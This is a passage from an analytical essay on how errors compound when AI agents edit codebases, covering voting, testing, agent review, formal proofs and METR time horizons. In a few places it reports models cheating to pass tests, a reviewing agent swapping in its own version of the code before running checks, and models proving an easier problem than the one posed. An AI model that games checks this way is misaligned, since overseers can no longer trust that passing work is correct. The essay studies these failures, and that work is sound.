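Errors that all attempts share set another floor on the error rate. Suppose that a single attempt still errs on 10% of edits overall, but that every attempt fails on 2% of edits, for example because every agent misreads the request. Errors on all other edits are independent.

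| Attempts | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2% of edits trap everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

Going from five attempts to nine nearly doubles the cost and removes half a percentage point. After that, extra votes achieve almost nothing.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) looked for such shared errors by repeating a 1986 experiment with coding agents. In the original, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program, which decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. The agents wrote 69 versions, of which 48 passed an entry test and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent.

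Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program needs the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Having three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One bad version with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the 387 average, and two sound versions can outvote it. Voting did not help when two of the three versions contained the geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Even so, Ron and colleagues consider voting useful because 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions.

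*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with older and mostly small models. On 224 contest problems, voting among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five versions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Errors overlapped most on unusual inputs, where a team would most want an independent check.

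Mixing vendors helps, but models from different companies also share mistakes. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes how Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT translated a C function into Python. The function adds 1 to a number, and all three models produced the same code without mentioning that the languages treat very large numbers differently. In C, the result can overflow, with unpredictable effects, while Python returns a larger number. The error is mild because most users would prefer Python's behaviour, but it shows that agreement between models is no evidence on a point that none of them addressed.

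Better models may not remove the problem of shared errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more among the more accurate models.

### A million steps without an error

When errors are nearly independent, voting can be extremely effective. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution had failed with more than about six discs.

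Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every vote on every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were often confused. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

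Suppose each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At a 1% error rate, each additional vote of required lead divides the remaining error by about 99.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
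| 1 vote | 1% | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

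Some errors were correlated. If all errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two of the million steps. Without the strict filter, this happened much more often, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The filter removed many of the correlated errors by rejecting confused answers before the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. They chose the puzzle because it isolates the ability to follow a known plan without mistakes. Every step has one correct answer, the position fits in a few lines, and the prompt included the plan.

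Ordinary software has none of these properties. Two correct refund functions rarely match character for character, so voting requires tests that compare how they behave, and the result is only as reliable as those tests. An edit can also depend on code that none of the voters has read, such as the sales report that broke when the shop switched to cents.

Most importantly, voting can't correct a mistake in how the work was divided into steps. If a planning agent wrongly decides that refunds should use the current discount, the refund will be wrong even if every voter implements that step correctly. Larger steps would leave fewer decisions to the planner, but the more decisions a step contains, the fewer attempts get all of them right. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of decisions per step. They report promising early results from agents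 that vote on how to divide a task, but they tested this on multiplying large numbers, not on writing software.

### Testing by the million

Many developers trust testing more than voting. Agents can write and run tests around the clock, much as Centaur's thousand machines did. They can also fuzz a program, which means running it on huge numbers of random or deliberately strange inputs and watching for crashes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the most optimistic case, arguing that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost, and that human review of AI code is unsustainable because the review queue grows as fast as the output.

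Fuzzing doesn't depend on a model's understanding of the request, because a crash is a fault under almost any reading. But issuing a wrong refund doesn't crash the program. Finding that error takes a test that contains the right amount, and an agent that misread the request can write the same misreading into the test.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. The study used faulty programs that five models had written for small Python tasks, and kept only faults that were fairly hard to find. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

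Coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, hides this weakness. It is the share of the code that the tests run, and agents can raise it by writing more tests. But *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when a model writes tests from faulty code, coverage is a poor indicator of whether they catch the fault. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault. A team that uses tokens on tests should therefore have an agent write them from the request before any code exists. Even then, the 25% figure suggests that most of the harder faults would go undetected.

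Trail of Bits gives an example of a repair that stopped a crash but broke the program. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself and rewrote that function. The tool stopped crashing but no longer produced any results. The repair would have passed a fuzzer looking for crashes, but it failed the tool's existing tests. The human reviewer then traced the crash to two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the computer's file system could not tell apart.

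Comparing the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs can catch some errors that cause no crash and that new tests miss. The shop's old code refunds 90 euros for the coat sold last week and the new code refunds 80, so the comparison exposes the regression. But it also flags every new order, because the owner meant to change those prices. Someone who knows what the owner intended has to separate the regressions from the intended changes.

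The two sides therefore disagree more about which errors matter most than about testing. Mass testing should reduce the failures in AI-written software that a computer can recognise without knowing what the software was meant to do, such as crashes and memory errors, but it does much less about errors that come from misreading a request.

### Agents that review agents

Another way to spend tokens is to have a second agent review each edit. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with all ten of their models, each of which judged 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same author. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

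Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Suppose one edit in ten is wrong, and a strict reviewer rejects half of the correct edits and 65% of the wrong ones, which is the most the results allow. Out of 100 edits, it would reject 45 correct ones to stop six or seven wrong ones. About 7% of the edits it accepted would still be wrong.

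These were hard cases, since the author had submitted every wrong implementation as finished. Reviewers did much better in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), where a coding agent that could run code accepted none of 157 faulty small programs and rejected 18% of 143 correct ones. But in 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, the agent first replaced the program it was judging with its own corrected version and ran only that version.

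A review can also do harm if the reviewer is weaker than the writer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested two models on contest problems, with reviewers that could not run the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Different models find somewhat different faults. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents, a third of which were code. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one.

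### One message from outside

Agents gain more from reliable information than from extra rounds of work. In another experiment, whenever a request failed, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair. The share of series that ended with a working codebase rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without telling it about the failure did not help, so the gain came from the information, not the extra attempt. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, its next request failed no more often than one in a codebase that had always been correct.

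Repeating the message brought diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of repaired mistakes rose from about 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as sending the bare message three times. The repairs also raised the share of series with a regression by 3 to 9 points.

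Occasional false alarms did little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the needless repairs left it correct. Rejecting one correct edit in ten lowered the success rate on whole series by at most two percentage points, but rejecting one in two, about as often as the strict reviewing agents did, cancelled most of the gain. A person who tries each feature and reports only that something is wrong would probably help more than any of the ten reviewing models.

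### Clean-up at OpenAI and Cursor

The companies that sell coding agents describe routines for repairing the errors that get through. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports on an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months. Agents did almost all the reviewing, and human review was optional.

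At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote down mechanical rules, such as using shared functions instead of writing new copies. Agents now regularly search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Another agent looks for outdated documentation. Automatic checks reject forbidden connections between parts of the program and give the agent instructions for correcting them.

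In the earlier model of defects, this routine raises c, the share of old defects that the team removes each week. Like Huntley's check on the diagnostics library, it works only on errors that someone has noticed and that a rule can describe. Lopopolo writes that the remedy for an agent's failure was almost never to "try harder", so the engineers looked for a missing tool or document and had the agent add it.

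The team also lets most edits through quickly and corrects them later, reasoning that corrections take little effort and waiting holds up work. This is sensible if people notice faults soon, and the product's hundreds of internal users might. OpenAI published no defect counts, and 1,500 edits in five months is only about 70 a week, so the team's success is weak evidence about codebases that accept thousands a day. Lopopolo acknowledges the team does not know whether the design will stay coherent over years.

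Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used far more computation. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser in close to a week. They wrote over a million lines and used trillions of tokens, or on the order of a million tokens per line. In an early version of the system, 20 agents with equal status got only as much done as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks, while a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue.

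Cursor dropped a separate quality-control role because it slowed the work more than it helped. It still restarts its agents periodically to stop them from drifting off the task. Lin writes that new agents could understand the browser's code and make progress in it, but gives no failure rates. The account therefore shows that many tokens can produce a large program quickly, but not how reliable or repairable that program is. Lin says another project, a migration that added 266,000 lines to Cursor's own codebase and removed 193,000, had passed early checks and still needed careful review.

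### Proof as the limiting case

Formal verification removes the model's judgement from the check. Someone writes a specification in a precise logical language, and an agent writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A small, conventional program then checks each step of the proof. This brings d close to 1 for behaviour the specification covers.

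Here, using more tokens directly increases reliability. If an agent finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten and its attempts are independent, 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one valid proof. The checker rejects the invalid attempts, so there is no need for a vote or a trusted reviewer. In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and the proof checker Lean confirmed many of the proofs.

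A proof checker confirms only the statement it receives. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a model sometimes replaces the original problem with an easier one and proves that instead. In the shop, an agent could write a valid proof that every refund equals the coat's price after the current discount, and the refunds would still be wrong.

A specification is easiest to get when a program should keep doing what it already does, because the old version serves as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with a proof of each translation. The company says this took about two person-days of human work and estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents made Lean functions more efficient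 and proved that their results stayed the same. The same kind of proof would have caught the "break" that became "continue" in the refactoring on Schneier's blog, but requiring the new version to match the old one also preserves every old bug.

Proofs about new behaviour are advancing too. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight verified projects. The best combination of agents and 2025 models solved over 80% of them. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents at GitHub studied three real codebases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), by contrast, Claude Code builds verified versions of published algorithms through a process that includes human review.

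Some verified code is already in everyday use. According to Lean (2026), Amazon's cloud service runs a verified component that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. The component has a proof of over 12,000 lines and runs more than twice as fast as a common unverified alternative on one of its main tasks. Microsoft is having parts of its main cryptographic library verified in the ordinary Rust code its engineers wrote.

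*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator Leo de Moura, argues that proof becomes a better choice than testing once AI makes proofs easy to produce. In his example, an AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections. The new code passes every test, but its running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker who measures that time could learn something about the key. A proof would expose this if the specification requires constant running time. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes real bugs in open-source projects where a formal specification can distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code, but the project's own tests cannot.

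The errors that remain lie outside the proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with Claude's help. The library's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, which jmason.ie (2026) calls the remarkable part of the result. The fuzzing found two bugs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumes is correct. The other let an attacker overload the program, and no proof excluded it because the specification did not cover it.

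## Whether better models can offset the errors

Instead of using more tokens, a team could wait for a better model. Waiting looks worthwhile if errors are independent, because halving the error rate then doubles the number of edits an agent can make before the chance of at least one error reaches 50%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy are therefore worth more than they seem. Increasing the number of edits from 64 to 128 requires raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. Increasing it from 512 to 1,024 requires raising accuracy from 99.86% to 99.93%, a gain that would be very hard to detect on a test of single edits.

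### When edits multiply as fast as errors fall

Doubling the number of edits cancels this gain. According to figures Willison reported, the number of changes Anthropic merged each day grew twelvefold between May and September 2026. To keep the daily number of errors constant, the error rate per change would have had to fall to a twelfth of its May level.

Models probably did not improve that fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's results, reports that the length of task the best agents complete half the time doubles about every 129 days. If error rates fell in the same proportion, they roughly halved over those four months, while the number of errors per day rose about sixfold. Across GitHub, merged changes only tripled in somewhat less than a year. At METR's pace, task lengths triple in about seven months, so better models may have roughly kept up with that growth.

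Existing defects make it harder for a better model to offset a higher volume of edits. In the earlier model of defects, a team that accepts 100 edits a week with an escape rate of 1% on clean code settles at 33 defects. Suppose a better agent halves that escape rate and the team doubles its edits. Clean code produces as many new errors as before, but each existing defect can now cause errors in twice as many edits, and the codebase settles at 100 defects. It stays at 33 only if the new agent is also half as likely to make an error because of an existing defect, or if the team repairs 7% of its defects each week instead of 5%.

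### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested how models perform after making errors, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The prompt contained all the necessary information and each word determined the next step, so any mistake was in carrying out a known plan.

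The first test covered seven open models from 2025, four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first addition. By the 15th turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although there was little room for them to improve on the first turn.

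Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's answers before turn 100 with all correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the further accuracy fell. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

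Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Explicit reasoning stopped self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each answer, they were about as accurate after a history of all wrong answers as after a history of all correct ones. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

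Reasoning also let models complete longer sums in a single reply. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at sums of four additions, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. At a success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000.

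Sinha and colleagues say that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Newer models seem to have largely stopped imitating their earlier mistakes, and an agent can ignore a wrong total from an earlier turn. But when it works on a codebase, it has to build on the existing code, including any mistakes in it. The newer agents in *FeatureArc* held steady until a stage failed.

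### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's time horizons cover more realistic tasks. Metavert lists the 50% and 80% horizons of recent models from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
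| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

A team that wants its agent to fail one time in five instead of one time in two has to give it tasks about four to ten times shorter. The ranking of models can also change with the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance.

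Even 80% is low for work on a codebase. If an agent gets one edit in five wrong and checks catch 90% of the faulty ones, an error is as likely as not after about 34 edits. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR (2026) does give a formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β taken from the table, Claude Mythos Preview would be 99% reliable on tasks of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks of about 19 seconds. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that a model with a 50% horizon of many hours is still far from the reliability that thousands of unreviewed edits would need.

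The gap between the two horizons also reflects differences between tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts can help only with the mixed third. A team would gain most from knowing in advance which tasks its agent always fails, but it can't learn this from the horizon.

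The newest models are hard to measure. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. It considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats to pass a codebase's tests, its edit is accepted with an error in it.

METR added longer tasks in its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most of the times people need for the new tasks are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

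The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results, including uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

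Equal doublings of a model's time horizon don't necessarily mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubled horizon is therefore only a rough sign that the error rate has halved.

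The horizon is also of little use for predicting how a model will do over a long series of edits. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a long task as work that can't easily be split up. Work on a codebase falls between these cases, because the edits arrive separately but depend on each other. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions, and METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

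### Edits that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an agent's edit on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, which is closer to how real projects accept edits. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model in November.

A maintainer's standard can cover things that tests miss, such as a second copy of an existing function, so the benchmark could reward some of the qualities that Horthy says training ignores. But the score isn't an error rate, because a maintainer may reject working code for its style or accept code with a bug that nobody notices until later.

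The score also doesn't measure how accepted edits affect later work. Testing this would require letting the agent continue from its accepted edits and comparing its later success with its success on the maintainers' own code. If the accepted edits made later ones no harder, a high score would be good evidence that a codebase can stay healthy. Otherwise, maintainers would be approving edits whose harm they cannot see.

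Evidence from real work also shows a gap between benchmark results and usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Do newer models decline more slowly?

Better models succeed more often at the first stage and keep more of that initial success rate, but the higher start may explain most of the difference. In *FeatureArc*, the strongest and weakest agents each lost 34 percentage points between the first stage and the complete feature, so the strongest kept 59% of its initial success rate and the weakest kept 34%. If every stage were as hard as the first and errors were independent, the strongest agent would complete the feature in about 52% of runs and the weakest in about 10%. They actually did so in 49% and 18% of runs, so the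 strongest agent did no better than its first-stage rate predicts. These results don't suggest that it handles earlier errors better, but features differ too much in length and difficulty for a firm conclusion.

Those two agents come from competing companies, but METR's data allow a comparison between an older and a newer model from the same company. From Claude Opus 4.5 to the early Claude Mythos Preview, five months later, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.8. Because these factors are nearly equal, the newer model can do longer tasks, but its success rate still falls with task length in much the same way.

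Benchmarks in which agents build on their own code show smaller gains, such as GPT-6 Astra's lead of three checkpoints over GPT-5.5 on *SlopCodeBench*. Snorkel AI's averages don't show whether the newer model's code quality declined more slowly, and *SWE-Milestone* covers models only up to early 2026.

### Why the problem may be temporary

The most convincing reason to expect improvement is that forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, for November.

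Weaknesses that looked built in have also disappeared. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used much the same compounding-error arithmetic in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Two years later, self-conditioning affected even very large models, but not those that reasoned before answering. Models could get better at noticing inherited defects in the same way. Agents already repair most of the old errors they notice, so a model that checked inherited code before building on it would remove much of the harm that *FeatureArc* measured. Developers could train for this by rewarding an agent for success at the end of a long series of edits instead of after each edit.

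Some of the improvement may not need a new model. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the software around a model often limits the length of the tasks the model can finish, and that the same model finishes longer tasks with better software. If error rates halve every few months and agents learn to repair the code they inherit, a codebase that is hard to maintain today could become easy to repair before it collapses.

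### Why it may persist

Progress on real work looks much slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that Google and OpenAI published about their own employees' use of agents. OpenAI's data appeared in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

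Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible or too vague at every length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon look very short. But the 50% horizon for this work is modest too, probably a few hours at most rather than a week, since The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

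Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). A codebase needs both routine edits and difficult ones, and an error in a difficult part can spoil many later edits.

People also use better models differently. A team that trusts its agent has less reason to read each edit, so the detection rate may fall along with the error rate. The team will probably also request more and larger edits, which is the volume problem Angel described. Errors from unrecorded intent, which a better model can't remove, will make up a growing share of the errors that remain. METR's judgment tasks suggest that design decisions may also improve late. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations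 for its own research and that none was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

### What would settle it

To distinguish between these cases, researchers could give two generations of a model the same series of several hundred requests and let each build its own codebase. At regular intervals, they would copy each codebase, repair every known defect in the copy, and have the model attempt the next request in both versions. The difference in success would measure the harm from old defects. This would be a better test than comparing horizons or merge rates, which would rise even if agents were as easily misled by old defects as before.

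If the problem is temporary, this difference should shrink with each generation of models, even late in the series. If it persists, newer models would make fewer errors on the repaired copy but lose about as much as older models on their own code. Peng and colleagues show how to divide a horizon residual among the stages of a task, which would show whether most of the loss comes in the late edits. They warn that this method identifies where a loss appears but not where it began, so the repaired copy is essential.

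Better AI models solve the problem of compounding errors only if they raise the limit on safe editing speed faster than people increase the number of edits. In the defect model, faster repair and less harm from each old defect both raise that limit. A company could look for signs of this in its own records by comparing how quickly its edits increase with how quickly it finds and removes old defects.

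## What has happened in real codebases

Open-source projects tend to become more complex after they adopt AI coding tools, and some studies find that agents' code needs more bug fixes than human code. There is much less evidence of collapse, where the average repair adds at least as many defects as it removes. The closest documented case is a C compiler that agents wrote in early 2026, but nobody counted how many of the repairs to it introduced new defects.

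### Before and after AI tools

Comparing a project before and after it adopts a tool is a poor way to measure the tool's effect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at ten projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands. All ten had more commits (saved changes) afterwards, and the total rose from 270 to 1,841. But some had made six or fewer commits before adopting the agent, so they would probably have grown anyway.

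*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a control group to deal with this. The researchers found 806 projects whose files included settings for Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such settings but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They then compared how much each group changed. If warnings rose by 50 in the Cursor projects and by 20 in the others, they would attribute 30 to Cursor.

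*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It separated projects with no earlier sign of AI tools from those that already used an AI editor.

| Study | Projects that adopted the tool | Lines added per month | Automatic warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
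| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | 806 | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, no earlier AI tool | 401 | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, earlier AI editor | 117 | −6% (could be chance) | +19% (could be chance) | +43% |

The warnings come from a program that inspects code without running it, and some are false alarms. Complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow, added up over the whole codebase.

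Development was faster for two months in the projects using Cursor, but the extra complexity and warnings remained. Much of the increase came from having more code. After accounting for growth in size, the researchers found that the Cursor projects were about 9% more complex than the others, with no clear difference in warnings. The effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings also made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused those effects.

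In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, projects that became more complex added fewer lines of code the following month. By the study's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about a fifth. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's gain in speed, so complexity can't explain why the gain vanished. The paper calls it highly plausible that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

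Both studies can show only that a project adopted a tool, not how much its developers used it. Teams that adopt AI may also differ from other teams in ways that matching misses. Two months before the first agent arrived, complexity was rising faster in the projects that already had an AI editor than in the matched projects, so agents can't have caused all the increase. Most Cursor users in the study adopted it before April 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

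*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects from the agent study by whether they had instruction files or similar settings for AI tools. Among projects that had not used an AI editor before, complexity rose by 53% in those without them and by 27% in those with them. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five, if the two groups are treated as independent.

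Even if the gap is real, the instruction files may not have caused it. The projects that had them were also more popular and more active, and some may have added the files only after agents were already in use. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, and experiments have found that instruction files do little to improve agents' success rates.

### What happens to agents' code after merging

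Code can become more complex without failing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) came closer to measuring failure by following every line that people and agents added to 182 projects over about a year. Agents' lines were no more likely than human lines to be changed or deleted overall, but they received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

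Corrective work also grew with the share of agent-written code. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were 8% higher. If one commit in five is corrective in a project with no agent-written code, extrapolating this relationship to a fully agent-written codebase would raise the proportion to about 35%. Most commits would still go to other work.

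The 49% figure depends on how researchers decide what a commit was for. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied the designs of five such studies to their own set of 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear overall difference in how soon people or agents changed the code, but the higher rate of corrective changes depended on the method used to classify commits.

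Across projects, code from the agent Devin appeared to need changes sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. That fell to 3 of 22 when Rahman and colleagues accounted for the way one commit often changes many lines in the same project. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most analyses. That doesn't necessarily mean the code was better, since a line can also survive because nobody uses it or nobody dares to change it.

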